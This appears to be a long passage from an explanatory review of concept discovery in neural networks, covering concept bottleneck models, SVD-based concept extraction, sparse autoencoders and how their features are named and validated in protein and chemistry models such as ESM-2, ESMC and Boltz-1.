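### Making predictions from discovered concepts

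A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores alone. Early versions needed labelled examples of every concept. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, obtain the concepts from a trained image network with CRAFT's factorisation. They compute the cosine similarity between an image's activation a and each concept vector wⱼ,

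sⱼ = (a · wⱼ) / (‖a‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

subtract a learned offset, keep only the k highest scores and train a linear classifier on them. A user can then calculate how much each concept contributed to a prediction, because the classifier simply adds up weighted scores.

On ImageNet, the model had 3,000 concepts but used only 42 per image. Its accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 80.9% for the original network, which gives a completeness of about 0.98 by Yeh and colleagues' formula. An earlier bottleneck model whose concepts came from a language model reached 78.1% accuracy and used more than 4,200 concepts per image.

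The accuracy alone is weak evidence that the concepts are good. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so 3,000 random directions would preserve nearly all of its information, and a classifier could do well with them. Schrodi and colleagues therefore compared the discovered concepts with random directions at different values of k. With few concepts per image, accuracy stayed high for the discovered concepts but fell quickly for the random directions. This is good evidence that the discovered concepts capture something useful, although the classifier is newly trained and may use them differently from the original network.

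The bottleneck works without anyone naming its concepts, but a chemist would still want to know what the 42 concepts behind a prediction were. Schrodi and colleagues illustrate each one with image crops. They also asked a vision-language model to label the concepts, but many of the labels were poor, especially for abstract concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) automates the naming and then uses a language model to discard concepts that are not visually identifiable or that rely on shortcuts such as the background. In science, that filter could remove both the unnamed patterns that a researcher hopes to find and the shortcuts that she needs to know about.

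*AnyBottle* (2026) adds discovered concepts one at a time, choosing at each step the one that best explains where the bottleneck disagrees with a conventional model. It can then use few concepts for easy inputs and more for hard ones. The procedure should transfer to any domain that has a trained network and a pool of concepts, but the paper tests it only on six image datasets and two text datasets.

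### Graziani and colleagues' three steps

In their 2023 paper, Graziani and colleagues use singular value decomposition (SVD) instead of NMF. Their first step writes the activations as

A = PΣQᵀ

The columns q₁, q₂, … of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. SVD picks these directions one at a time, much as principal component analysis does, starting with the one along which the activations extend furthest. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how far the activations extend along each direction, and P holds the inputs' rescaled positions along these directions.

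For the three molecules, q₁ is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), with a singular value of 4.24, and q₂ is (0.71, 0, −0.71), with a singular value of 2. The first direction roughly measures how much of either feature a molecule has. The second measures ring minus chlorine. Neither direction matches the ring vector or the chlorine vector, and SVD could not have returned both of those vectors because they are not perpendicular.

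Graziani and colleagues describe the singular vectors as directions of high variance. But unlike principal component analysis, their formula does not subtract the average activation first, so the leading direction may mostly reflect what all inputs share. In the example, q₁ points exactly towards the average.

A direction can have a large singular value without affecting the output, so the second step ranks the directions again. With aᵢ for the activation of input i and ∇g for the gradient of the output, the score of direction j is

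rⱼ = average over i of [∇g(aᵢ) · qⱼ] × [aᵢ · qⱼ]

The first factor is TCAV's directional derivative, and the second is the input's position along the direction. Their product is large only when the output is sensitive to the direction and the input lies far along it.

The average can be close to zero even for an important direction, because products with opposite signs cancel. Suppose the gradient in the example is always (1, 0, −1), so that the output depends only on q₂. The three products for q₂ are 2, −2 and 0, which average to zero, the same score as q₁. For classification, Graziani and colleagues average within one class, subtract the average for the other classes and divide by the standard deviation of those classes. This makes cancellation less likely if the members of a class lie on the same side.

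The third step splits directions that mix several concepts. It uses a clustering method that *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) introduced for single neurons. The program takes the inputs whose activations lie furthest along a direction. Hierarchical clustering, with a distance threshold set by the user, determines the number of groups, and k-means then sorts the inputs into that many groups. The program drops outliers and very small groups, and the average activation of each remaining group becomes a concept vector.

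This step split one direction into the police logo and the dog fur, and another into babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Most singular vectors needed no splitting, but many single neurons did. The new vectors are no longer perpendicular, so the final concepts don't have to meet the constraint used to find the candidates.

### Tests on photographs and criminal records

Most of the tests used Inception-V3, an image network trained on ImageNet. Thirty participants answered ten questions, each showing four image regions from one concept and one from another. They identified the odd one out with an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 20% for guessing. Participants also accepted one another's labels more than 91% of the time.

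In a similar test of CRAFT's concepts with five crops, machine-learning experts scored 70% and other people scored 61%. These scores are lower than those in the test by Graziani and colleagues, but they are not comparable because Fel and colleagues took each intruder from the same class as the other crops. The ten concepts in the test by Graziani and colleagues came from ten different classes, which probably made the intruders easier to spot.

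To check whether the network used the concepts, Graziani and colleagues set to zero the weights most closely linked to each concept vector, which for one concept meant 204 of 2,048. Removing five concepts this way cut test accuracy from 0.762 to 0.676, while zeroing random weights cut it only to 0.734. The discovered directions therefore involve weights that matter more than average. However, the second step had already selected directions with a large effect on the output, so random weights are a weak baseline. Zeroing weights also damages any other concept that depends on them. A more specific test would remove only the part of each activation that lies along the concept vector.

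They also tested the method on a network trained on COMPAS, a table of criminal records and demographic details for nearly 19,000 defendants, to predict whether a person would offend again. Each of the three discovered concepts was a weighted mixture of inputs, and the number of prior arrests was prominent in all three. The explanations did well on a benchmark that changes important and unimportant inputs and measures the effect on the prediction. But they never asked the participants to interpret these mixtures. The same method would turn a cell profile into a weighted list of genes, and a biologist would have to work out what the list represents.

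An unnamed direction can still help find odd inputs. In the workshop paper *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) flagged images with unusual positions along the discovered directions. These included drawings, blurred pictures and photographs with two valid labels. Among 1,000 validation images, accuracy was 0.73 for the 22% they flagged and 0.78 for the rest. With only about 220 flagged images, chance could explain that difference.

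None of these experiments used biological or chemical data, although AIhub's interview with Mara Graziani describes both fields as a focus of future work.

### What replaces the definition

The three molecules show what each constraint favours.

| Method | What counts as a concept | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | a group of similar activations | "both" joins one group or forms its own |
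| NMF | a part that inputs can only add | ring; chlorine |
| SVD | a far-reaching direction, perpendicular to the others | either feature; ring minus chlorine |

The example suits NMF because each feature only adds to the activations. A network might instead store acidity and basicity as opposite values along one direction, say (1, 0) and (−1, 0). SVD would find that direction, but NMF could not represent the negative value.

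The assumption that concepts are perpendicular fits science poorly, because many scientific concepts overlap. Every pyrazole contains a nitrogen–nitrogen bond, so there is little reason to expect a network to represent the two at right angles. Yang and Mahony found that similar motifs had similar concept vectors in their FOXA1 model, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

Methods that reconstruct the activations also favour common concepts. A concept present in half of the molecules that shifts the activation by 2 adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. A concept present in 1% of them must shift it by about 10 to add as much. This is a problem for toxicology, where a rare chemical group may determine the prediction for the few molecules that contain it. Graziani and colleagues' second step can rank that group's direction higher, but only if the decomposition has separated it from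 everything else.

A weakness of grouping activations by similarity is that the network, not the scientist, determines which ones are close together. Two molecules may be neighbours because they are both aromatic or because they are the same size. A person then has to work out from the examples in the group which property matters.

Discovery also requires the user to choose the inputs, the layer and the number of concepts, and in the method of Graziani and colleagues, the threshold for splitting them. These choices influence the result less directly than listing the concepts to test, but they can still determine whether a program finds "aromatic", splits it into several groups or merges it with "flat".

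### Later uses in biology and chemistry

Later studies have applied concept discovery in both fields, mostly with other methods. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) applies ACE to plant diseases, but its inputs are photographs, so segmentation works as usual. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* (2024) looks for concepts in models of microscope images. The features it finds respond to visible properties such as elongated cells or densely packed nuclei. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) studies a chemistry foundation model with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a much larger dictionary of directions.

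*LatentFlow* (2026) tracks clusters in the latent space of a molecular network during training. In a case study, an expert began with a coarse division of molecules into aryl (containing an aromatic ring) and alkyl (built on chains of singly bonded carbon). The clusters matched this division less and less as training went on. The expert inspected the molecules and found that two concepts missing from the initial division, size and the presence of halogens such as chlorine, helped to explain the new clusters.

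A chemist who tested the trained network only for "aryl" would have missed both properties. But this is one expert's reading of one case, and the clusters alone don't show that the predictions depend on size or halogens. To test the effect of halogens, the chemist could replace a hydrogen atom with chlorine in many molecules and measure how the predictions change. Size is harder to isolate because enlarging a molecule usually changes other properties too.

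## Sparse autoencoders and how their features get names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) factorises a layer's activations, as NMF and SVD do, but it can find many more directions than the layer has neurons, and it describes each activation with only a few of them. It can therefore capture rare patterns that a method limited to 25 concepts tends to miss. However, the thousands of features it produces are identified only by number.

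### More properties than neurons

An MIT News report on protein models gives the example of a network that represents a protein with 480 neurons. Proteins have far more than 480 properties worth knowing, so each neuron responds to several. Only a few of these properties apply to any one residue (an amino acid in the protein's chain), so a network can give each property its own direction in the space of neuron activations, even when there are more properties than neurons. This arrangement is called superposition.

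A layer with two neurons could hold three properties in this way, say "binds zinc" at (1, 0), "lies in a helix" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "faces water" at (−0.5, −0.87). For a residue that only binds zinc, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a cutoff at zero gives the right answer. A residue that binds zinc and lies in a helix has the activation (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the cutoff still works, but each property appears at half strength. A residue with all three properties has the activation (0, 0), and the layer loses all of them. Superposition therefore works only if few properties occur together. Larger layers can hold many more directions that barely interfere with one another.

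*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes linear superposition as the assumption behind SAEs. This assumption can fail, as can the straight-line assumption behind CAVs. If a network stores a concept in several separate places, as in the striped animals example, an SAE will probably need several features to represent it.

### Encoder, decoder and cost

An SAE is itself a small network, which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to explain. Its encoder turns an activation a into a list z of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

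z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two vectors b are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. A feature's strength can't be negative, but its direction can contain negative numbers. Acidity and basicity could therefore be two features with opposite directions, which NMF does not allow.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce

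L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction loss ‖a − â‖² measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The L1 penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight.

Among descriptions that reconstruct an activation equally well, training favours the one with the lowest L1 penalty. For example, the activation (3, 4) is 3 units of the direction (1, 0) plus 4 units of (0, 1), which gives a penalty of 7. It is also 5 units of the single direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives a penalty of 5, so training favours the single feature. The comparison is fair only because all three directions have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller.

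The description with the lower sparsity penalty may not be the one a scientist wants. Suppose the first axis represents a ring and the second a chlorine atom, and three molecules have activations (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4). A dictionary with just the two axes reconstructs all three with a total penalty of 14. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) lowers the total to 12, so an SAE with space for a third feature will tend to learn "ring and chlorine", even though the network represents the combination by adding the two separate directions. The "ring" feature is then inactive on the molecule that has both, and a chemist who used it to find rings would miss half of the molecules that have one.

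The encoder can keep the ring feature at zero on (3, 4) by using the weights (1, −0.75), since 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0. The decoder's direction for the feature remains (1, 0). The encoder's weights are good for detecting the feature, while the decoder's direction is what the feature adds to the activation. Pahde and colleagues drew the same distinction between a classifier's CAV and a pattern-based one.

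The L1 penalty also makes features too weak. With λ = 1 and only the direction (0.6, 0.8), the total cost is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5 instead of 5. The TopK form of the SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K strongest features for each activation:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

With K = 1, the single direction still does better because it reconstructs (3, 4) perfectly, while the better of the two axes leaves a squared error of 9. With K = 2, both descriptions reconstruct the point perfectly, so TopK does not favor either.

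K, the number of active features, varies widely between studies. The SAE that Biohub, a research organisation, uses most for its protein model ESMC turns 2,560 numbers per residue into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studies an SAE with 2,048 features for a layer of 384 numbers. This SAE is sparse only in a loose sense, because its K is 256, two-thirds of the layer's size.

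A low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that the SAE has kept what the model needs. Liu and colleagues therefore put the rebuilt activation back into the model and compute the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the rebuilt activation − normal loss) / (loss with the activation set to zero − normal loss)

If the model's loss is normally 2.0, but is 2.1 with rebuilt activations and 3.0 with zeros, the fraction of loss recovered by the SAE is 0.9. This score resembles Yeh and colleagues' completeness, but a high score is easy to get because replacing a whole layer with zeros raises the loss so much.

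Some features in the dictionary usually go unused. If ReLU or TopK sets a feature to zero for every activation, the feature gets no training signal to improve it. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as alive if its encoder weights and decoder direction have a cosine similarity above 0.1. In the layer they study most closely, 743 of the 2,048 features were alive and fired on at least 20 residues.

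### How finely a dictionary splits a concept

The size of the dictionary is a setting that affects which concepts appear. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

A general feature may disappear when a larger dictionary splits it into specific ones. Suppose zinc sites have the activation (4, 1) and calcium sites have (4, −1). A single "metal" feature at (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 1 for each site. Two features, one aligned with each kind of site, leave no error and have an L1 penalty of about 4.1 per site. Keeping the "metal" feature and adding features for the difference would also leave no error, but the penalty would be 5. The larger dictionary therefore tends to replace "binds metal" with "binds zinc"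 and "binds calcium". A biologist who found no feature for metal binding could not conclude that the model lacks the concept, and an ordinary CAV might find it immediately.

*Matryoshka* SAEs allow broad and narrow features to exist side by side by training nested dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation alone, and each larger one adds detail. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a protein model with three billion parameters and reports that they match or exceed L1 and TopK SAEs in language modelling and structure prediction.

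No dictionary size is correct in general. For one layer of each ESMC model, Biohub offers five sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072, and six values of K. A concept such as aromaticity might appear as one feature in one dictionary and as several in another, so counting the features would not settle the disagreement between Solà and the chemists who consider aromaticity multidimensional.

### Matching features to annotations

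The simplest way to name a feature is to compare it with labels that already exist. Many protein studies use SwissProt, a database whose curators have marked properties such as binding sites on individual residues. The user picks a threshold, counts the feature as firing on each residue where its strength is above that threshold, and treats the feature as a detector for each annotation in turn. Precision, recall and the F-score (usually called F1 in these studies) are calculated as in Yang and Mahony's motif tests, but over residues instead of sequences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used this kind of matching to link up to 2,548 features per layer of the protein model ESM-2 to known concepts.

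F1 penalises features that are narrower than the annotation. Consider a set of 100,000 residues, 1,000 of which bind zinc, and these two features:

| | Fires on | Of which bind zinc | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow feature | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Broad feature | 1,500 | 800 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The narrow feature may detect one type of zinc site almost perfectly, but the broad feature scores higher, so it gets the name.

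Results also depend on the threshold, since a lower one raises recall and usually lowers precision. Liu and colleagues try eight thresholds for each concept and keep the one with the highest F1. That is reasonable, but the best result from eight thresholds and thousands of features will look good partly by luck, so the user should recompute F1 on proteins not used to choose the feature and threshold.

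Features match simple concepts best. For each concept and layer in Boltz-1, an open-source program that predicts protein structures, Jedryszek and Crook picked the feature with the highest F1. These scores averaged 0.84 for amino acid identity and 0.67 for secondary structure (local shapes such as helices), but only 0.21 for SwissProt's functional annotations. Biologists most want to find the functions, but judged by F1 alone, the dictionaries would seem to barely contain them.

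### Enrichment and false discoveries

Enrichment measures how much more common an annotation is where the feature fires:

fold enrichment = (share of firing residues with the annotation) / (share of all residues with the annotation)

In the example, 1% of all residues bind zinc, so the narrow feature has a fold enrichment of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and the broad one about 53, which reverses the ranking. Enrichment is better for finding narrow features, but it can be very high for a feature that covers almost none of the concept.

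A test such as Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an enrichment at least this large if the feature and the annotation were unrelated. But comparing 16,384 features with 143 concepts takes about 2.3 million tests, so a threshold of p < 0.01 would let through about 23,000 matches even if no feature were related to any concept.

The usual remedy is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted matches that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the tolerated rate. It then accepts the first k matches. With q = 0.05 and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.5, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure accepts the first three matches.

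This works only if the p-values are correct. Neighbouring residues in a protein are not independent, so a test that counts ten residues of a single zinc site as ten observations will make the evidence look too strong. Jedryszek and Crook address this by resampling whole proteins 2,000 times and reporting the resulting range of fold enrichments.

Enrichment also depends on the comparison group. Zinc usually binds to histidine or cysteine, so any feature that fires only on those two amino acids will look enriched for zinc, even if its activation doesn't depend on the metal. Four apparent zinc features had enrichments of 23 to 79 when compared with all residues, but 6 to 13 when compared with histidines and cysteines alone. The lower values are still strong evidence that the features respond to more than the amino acid.

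An annotation may define a feature poorly even when the feature's firings are strongly enriched for it. Only 17% of one feature's firings on lysine or arginine were at annotated binding or active sites, although this was 20 times the rate expected by chance. The other firings may be at sites that nobody has annotated, or the feature may represent something else that is common near binding and active sites.

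### Descriptions from language models

A language model can propose names that aren't in any list of annotations. It reads stretches of protein on which a feature fires strongly, often along with the protein's name and some annotations, and writes a sentence describing what they share. A second model then uses the sentence to predict how strongly the feature will fire on new proteins. The sentence's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activations.

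A low score is hard to interpret, because the feature may have no clear meaning or the first model may have described it badly. A high score can also mislead, depending on which proteins the test includes. Jedryszek and Crook demonstrated this with ten features that each fire on a particular amino acid, but only in certain contexts. For each feature, they scored a crude description under which it fires on every occurrence of its amino acid. The median correlation was rightly low, at 0.08, on random stretches of protein. It rose to 0.47 when half of the test stretches came from the feature's strongest activations, because the test then had too few places where the amino acid occurs and the feature does not fire.

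A fair test of a feature's description has to use held-out inputs that are not too similar to the ones used to write the description. It also has to include inputs that seem to fit the description but do not make the feature fire.

### Testable descriptions in Boltz-1

Jedryszek and Crook mainly propose asking separately whether a feature is coherent and whether its description is true, two questions that this kind of scoring combines. They sampled 150 features that fire relatively rarely in one layer of Boltz-1 and kept 141 after removing those that fired too widely or in too few proteins.

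To test coherence, they used an odd-one-out task like the ones Ghorbani and colleagues gave to people. They showed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of 33 residues. In four, the highlighted residues were ones on which the feature fired. The fifth came from elsewhere, and its highlights were copied from another of the feature's examples so that the model could not easily identify it by their positions. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model reached the pass mark of 50% on 17 of the 141 features.

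In an early version of the task, Claude could write only 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, and it scored 17% on 20 features that simply detect an amino acid. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these easy cases, Jedryszek and Crook might have concluded that the dictionary had no meaningful features.

Most of the features that passed had a consistent amino acid. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was slightly more accurate than Claude (36% against 34%), and 16 of the 17 features would have passed on that rule alone. In 150 trials where the odd one out had the same main amino acid as the others, Claude was right only 15% of the time. At least with this model and prompt, the task tested a very simple kind of coherence.

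A separate request to the same model produced the descriptions. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about the amino acid and any claim about its context. For example, "Zinc coordination by histidine or cysteine" predicts that the feature fires on those amino acids and favours those at annotated zinc sites. They counted a context claim as confirmed if the whole 95% interval for its enrichment lay above 1.

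All 17 claims about amino acids held, as expected, because Claude had seen the highlighted residues. Of the 16 testable context claims, 11 held. Only about 0.4 would hold by chance, so the descriptions contain real information. Two of the five failures rest on only four and seven residues inside the claimed context, too few for a firm verdict. In a clearer failure, a feature described as "proline at structural boundaries" fired on 86.5% of all prolines, so the part about boundaries was wrong.

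The best result concerns kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Many kinases have the motif histidine–arginine–aspartate (HRD) at the site where the reaction takes place. One feature fired on the histidine in nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data. In proteins with the motif, it fired on no other residue. Its enrichment among histidines was 114.

These checks are not fully independent of the descriptions, because Claude's input included SwissProt annotations near the highlighted residues. For the kinase feature, it included an active-site label on the aspartate of the same motif. Removing the proteins in Claude's input changed none of the verdicts. Removing every protein from which the pipeline had drawn an example left two features, including the kinase one, with too little data, and a third no longer passed.

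The descriptions were more accurate for specialised features than for general ones. Ten of the 17 features fired on their amino acid only in particular contexts, and the descriptions' claims about those contexts held for nine of them. The other seven fired on their amino acid more generally, and only two of their six testable context claims held. Six of the seven general features would meet Simon and Zou's standard for an amino-acid feature, an F1 above 0.5, but none of the ten specialised features would.

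A check for repeatability had a similar bias. Jedryszek and Crook compared dictionaries trained from three random starting points. Nine of the 17 features that recurred most reliably passed the odd-one-out test, compared with eight of the other 124, so repeatability helps to pick out promising features. But in a study of this size, training the two extra dictionaries would probably take more work than the shorter list of features saves. Using the check as a filter would also have discarded all four zinc features and the kinase feature, which fell below the cutoff. One of the zinc features also failed the odd-one-out test, with 42%, although its description held.

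The most useful part of this study is breaking each description into claims that could prove false, and most biologists could do the same. The sample is small, though, and the researchers chose to study rarely firing features after an earlier design had found nothing. They also matched each description to a database category by hand. None of the checks shows whether Boltz-1 uses these features to predict structures. Testing that would require changing the features and observing the effect.

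### The 16,384 labels of ESMC

Biohub (2026) released ESMC in May 2026, after training it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Candido, Hayes and colleagues wrote the accompanying preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* (Biohub, *ESMC 6B*). Its main SAE covers the 60th of 80 layers in the largest model. The researchers set the SAE's dictionary size to 16,384 before training, so that number is not a discovery about proteins, although Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* says that they "find 16,384 features".

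GPT-5 labelled the features. *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo's set of slides about the preprint, describes a system in which several GPT-5 agents examine the SwissProt proteins that most activate a feature, along with their functional annotations and secondary structure. The agents propose a description, check it on other parts of the data and revise it. Some proteins are held out for further checks. The result contains a summary of the concept, a description of the activation pattern and some example proteins.

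This procedure is more thorough than asking once for a sentence. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, report that it produced a description for each of the 16,384 features. The largest categories were structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and protein domains (2,254), while 1,189 features concerned catalysis. The eleven named categories account for all but 271 features.

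Such complete coverage is a reason for caution, because a language model asked to describe a feature will normally write something whether or not there is a pattern to describe. Claude wrote descriptions for all 141 features in the Boltz-1 study, but only 17 had passed the coherence test. That ratio is weak evidence about ESMC, since the two studies differ in their models, dictionaries and choice of features. Before relying on a description, a user still needs to know how well it predicted the held-out proteins.

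Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 classes a microbial enzyme belongs to. A linear classifier given only the identities of the 64 strongest features in each protein was right 79% of the time. A standard search for similar sequences reached 80%, and a classifier given only which three-residue fragments each protein contained reached 57%. The features carry information about function, but the classifier doesn't use their descriptions, so it would do equally well if they were wrong. The main benchmark also leaves out ESMC's raw activations, so it can't show whether the SAE adds anything to them.

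The labels of the most informative features made biochemical sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules with water, the top feature was labeled as a catalytic site typical of one large hydrolase family. But GPT-5 wrote the labels using SwissProt annotations, and the test enzymes also came from SwissProt, so this agreement is only partly independent evidence.

### Building the annotations into training

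A researcher can reserve some of an SAE's features for named concepts before training, rather than naming them afterwards. Liu and colleagues do this in ProtSAE because they found that the features of ordinary SAEs often mix several concepts. The concept labels in ProtSAE come mainly from the Gene Ontology, a structured vocabulary for what proteins do, the processes they take part in and where in the cell they occur.

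ProtSAE divides its dictionary into defined features, one for each chosen concept, and free features. A classifier trained on the annotations predicts each concept from the activation. The encoder uses the classifier's direction for the matching defined feature and learns only its scale. The reconstruction loss cannot change this direction. When Liu and colleagues removed that restriction, reconstruction improved slightly, but the features became much worse at predicting the concepts.

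Without intervention, the SAE tended to reconstruct activations from the free features rather than the defined ones. ProtSAE therefore forces a defined feature to be active whenever the classifier gives its concept a probability above 0.5. For example, if the free features have an average strength of 2 and the defined feature has a strength of only 0.5, ProtSAE raises the defined feature to 2. This keeps the defined features in use, but their strengths depend partly on this rule and not only on the activation.

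The training also includes logical relations from the Gene Ontology. Each concept is represented by a ball, and if every case of concept A is also a case of concept B, the loss pushes A's ball inside B's. Plain SAEs are trained without these relations and can split or merge concepts in ways that contradict them.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on predicting protein functions, using activations from the largest version of ESM-2. The linear probe in the table is a classifier trained directly on those activations, much like the classifier used to compute a CAV. F_max is the best F-score over all thresholds, while the two areas measure performance in a way that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Higher values are better for every metric.

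| Method | F_max | Area under precision–recall curve | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE beats the ordinary SAE by a wide margin, but it had a considerable advantage because its dictionary learned from the annotations and the ordinary SAE's did not. The linear probe is a fairer comparison, and ProtSAE's results against it are mixed. The table also shows that if the user already has good labels for a concept, a simple classifier on the activations finds it better than the features of a TopK SAE do.

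ProtSAE's named directions, unlike a probe's, also help to rebuild the activation, so a user can strengthen a concept and pass the result back through the model. Liu and colleagues did this for seven concepts while ESM-2 filled in proteins with half of their residues hidden. The predicted structures of the completed proteins became more similar to those of natural proteins with the chosen property.

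However, the defined features can't be used to discover new concepts. They are similar to CAVs and depend on examples in the same way, so if two databases treat a concept differently, ProtSAE will learn the version in its training data. The free features can still capture unknown concepts, but they still have to be named, as in any other SAE.

Missing annotations are another problem, because ProtSAE's classifier treats a protein without a label as a negative example, although often nobody has tested it for the function. Training therefore suppresses the feature on some proteins that have the function. An ordinary SAE might have activated on them and given a biologist something to follow up.

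### Known concepts and everything else

Annotations can only provide names for concepts the annotators already knew. A feature that matches nothing in SwissProt may represent a new concept, a known concept that SwissProt doesn't record, a mixture of several concepts, or noise. All of these get the same low score, so the procedure can't identify which features represent new concepts, the ones that would interest a scientist most.

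The scores also favour features that miss what the database misses. If a protein set has 200 zinc sites and SwissProt lists 100 of them, a feature that fires on all 200 has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, because its correct detections of the unlisted sites count as errors. A feature that fires only on the listed sites, perhaps because they belong to well-studied protein families, gets an F1 of 1 even though it misses half the zinc sites.

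Disputed concepts are also difficult because a feature's score can depend on the definition used. A feature in a chemistry model may match "aromatic" well under RDKit's rules and poorly under another program's. The user can report both scores, as with CAVs, but the higher one shows only which program's labels are closer to what the network learned, not which definition is right. A network trained on SMILES strings from RDKit had RDKit's labels in its input, which could raise the score under RDKit's rules.

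Using language models to write the descriptions reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. GPT-5 can combine known ideas into a phrase that no database contains, such as a particular amino acid at the end of a particular kind of helix. But it learned its vocabulary from the existing literature, and in both protein studies the language model, GPT-5 or Claude, had annotations to work from. A language model is likely to describe an unfamiliar pattern as the nearest familiar one. Checking the description against annotations can expose that mistake only if the annotations distinguish the two patterns.

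Other evidence can separate some unnamed features from noise. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports features that help predict protein properties but have no known functional association. If such a feature still predicts well in new protein families, it is unlikely to be noise, although it may represent something uninteresting, such as the group of organisms the proteins came from.

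Researchers could also test how well a naming method handles unknown concepts by hiding a known one. For example, they could delete every zinc annotation before the naming starts and see whether the method still distinguishes zinc features from meaningless ones. A language model used for naming would already have learned about zinc in training, so a strict test would need a concept that biologists first described after the model's training data ended.

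## Discovered features in models of proteins, genomes and cells

Many of the features discovered in biological models come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on protein models. Protein databases label individual residues in detail, so a biologist can often check what a protein feature responds to. Other studies examine models of genomes, single cells and microscope images, where labels are fewer or coarser. All of these studies report features that match known biology, but their standards for a match differ widely.

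### Features and neurons in ESM-2

Simon and Zou trained a separate SAE for each of the six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2. They compared the SAE features and the layers' original neurons with 433 SwissProt concepts. A feature or neuron counted as matching a concept if its F1 with that concept was above 0.5, both in the proteins used to find the match and in held-out proteins.

| | Neurons | SAE features |
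|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share that match | 14% | 25% |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

Simon and Zou found up to 46 neurons per layer of ESM-2 that match known biological concepts, compared with up to 2,548 dictionary features. They take this gap as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores its concepts in superposition. Much of the gap comes from the size of the dictionary, which has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The rise in the number of concepts matched, from 15 to 143, is more convincing, although a larger dictionary also gives each concept more chances to match a feature.

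As a control, they shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys whatever it learned in training, and trained SAEs of the same size on the result. Hundreds of the new features detected individual amino acids, but none matched any of the more complex biological concepts. The matches to those concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned and not only on the number of features. Because SAEs can find amino-acid detectors even in the shuffled network, such detectors are weak evidence that a model has learned biology.

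Single neurons are still a weak baseline, because a linear classifier that uses all 320 neurons together might detect many of the 143 concepts, just as the linear probe outperformed the TopK SAE in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The SAE's advantage is that it separates these concepts into individual features without labelled examples.

### What a SwissProt match leaves out

Simon and Zou changed how they calculate recall because ordinary F1 penalises narrow features. One of their features fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It never fires outside the annotated domain, so its precision is 1. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so the feature's recall is only 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1.

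This keeps narrow features but makes their names less exact. The name "tyrosine recombinase domain" gives the feature's location but not what distinguishes the two residues from the hundreds around them.

A label can also be narrower than what the feature detects. Three features with similar directions matched the annotation for the beta barrel (a sheet rolled into a tube) of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial proteins. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, while the other two fire on beta barrels more generally. A user who read only the labels would think all three detect the same thing.

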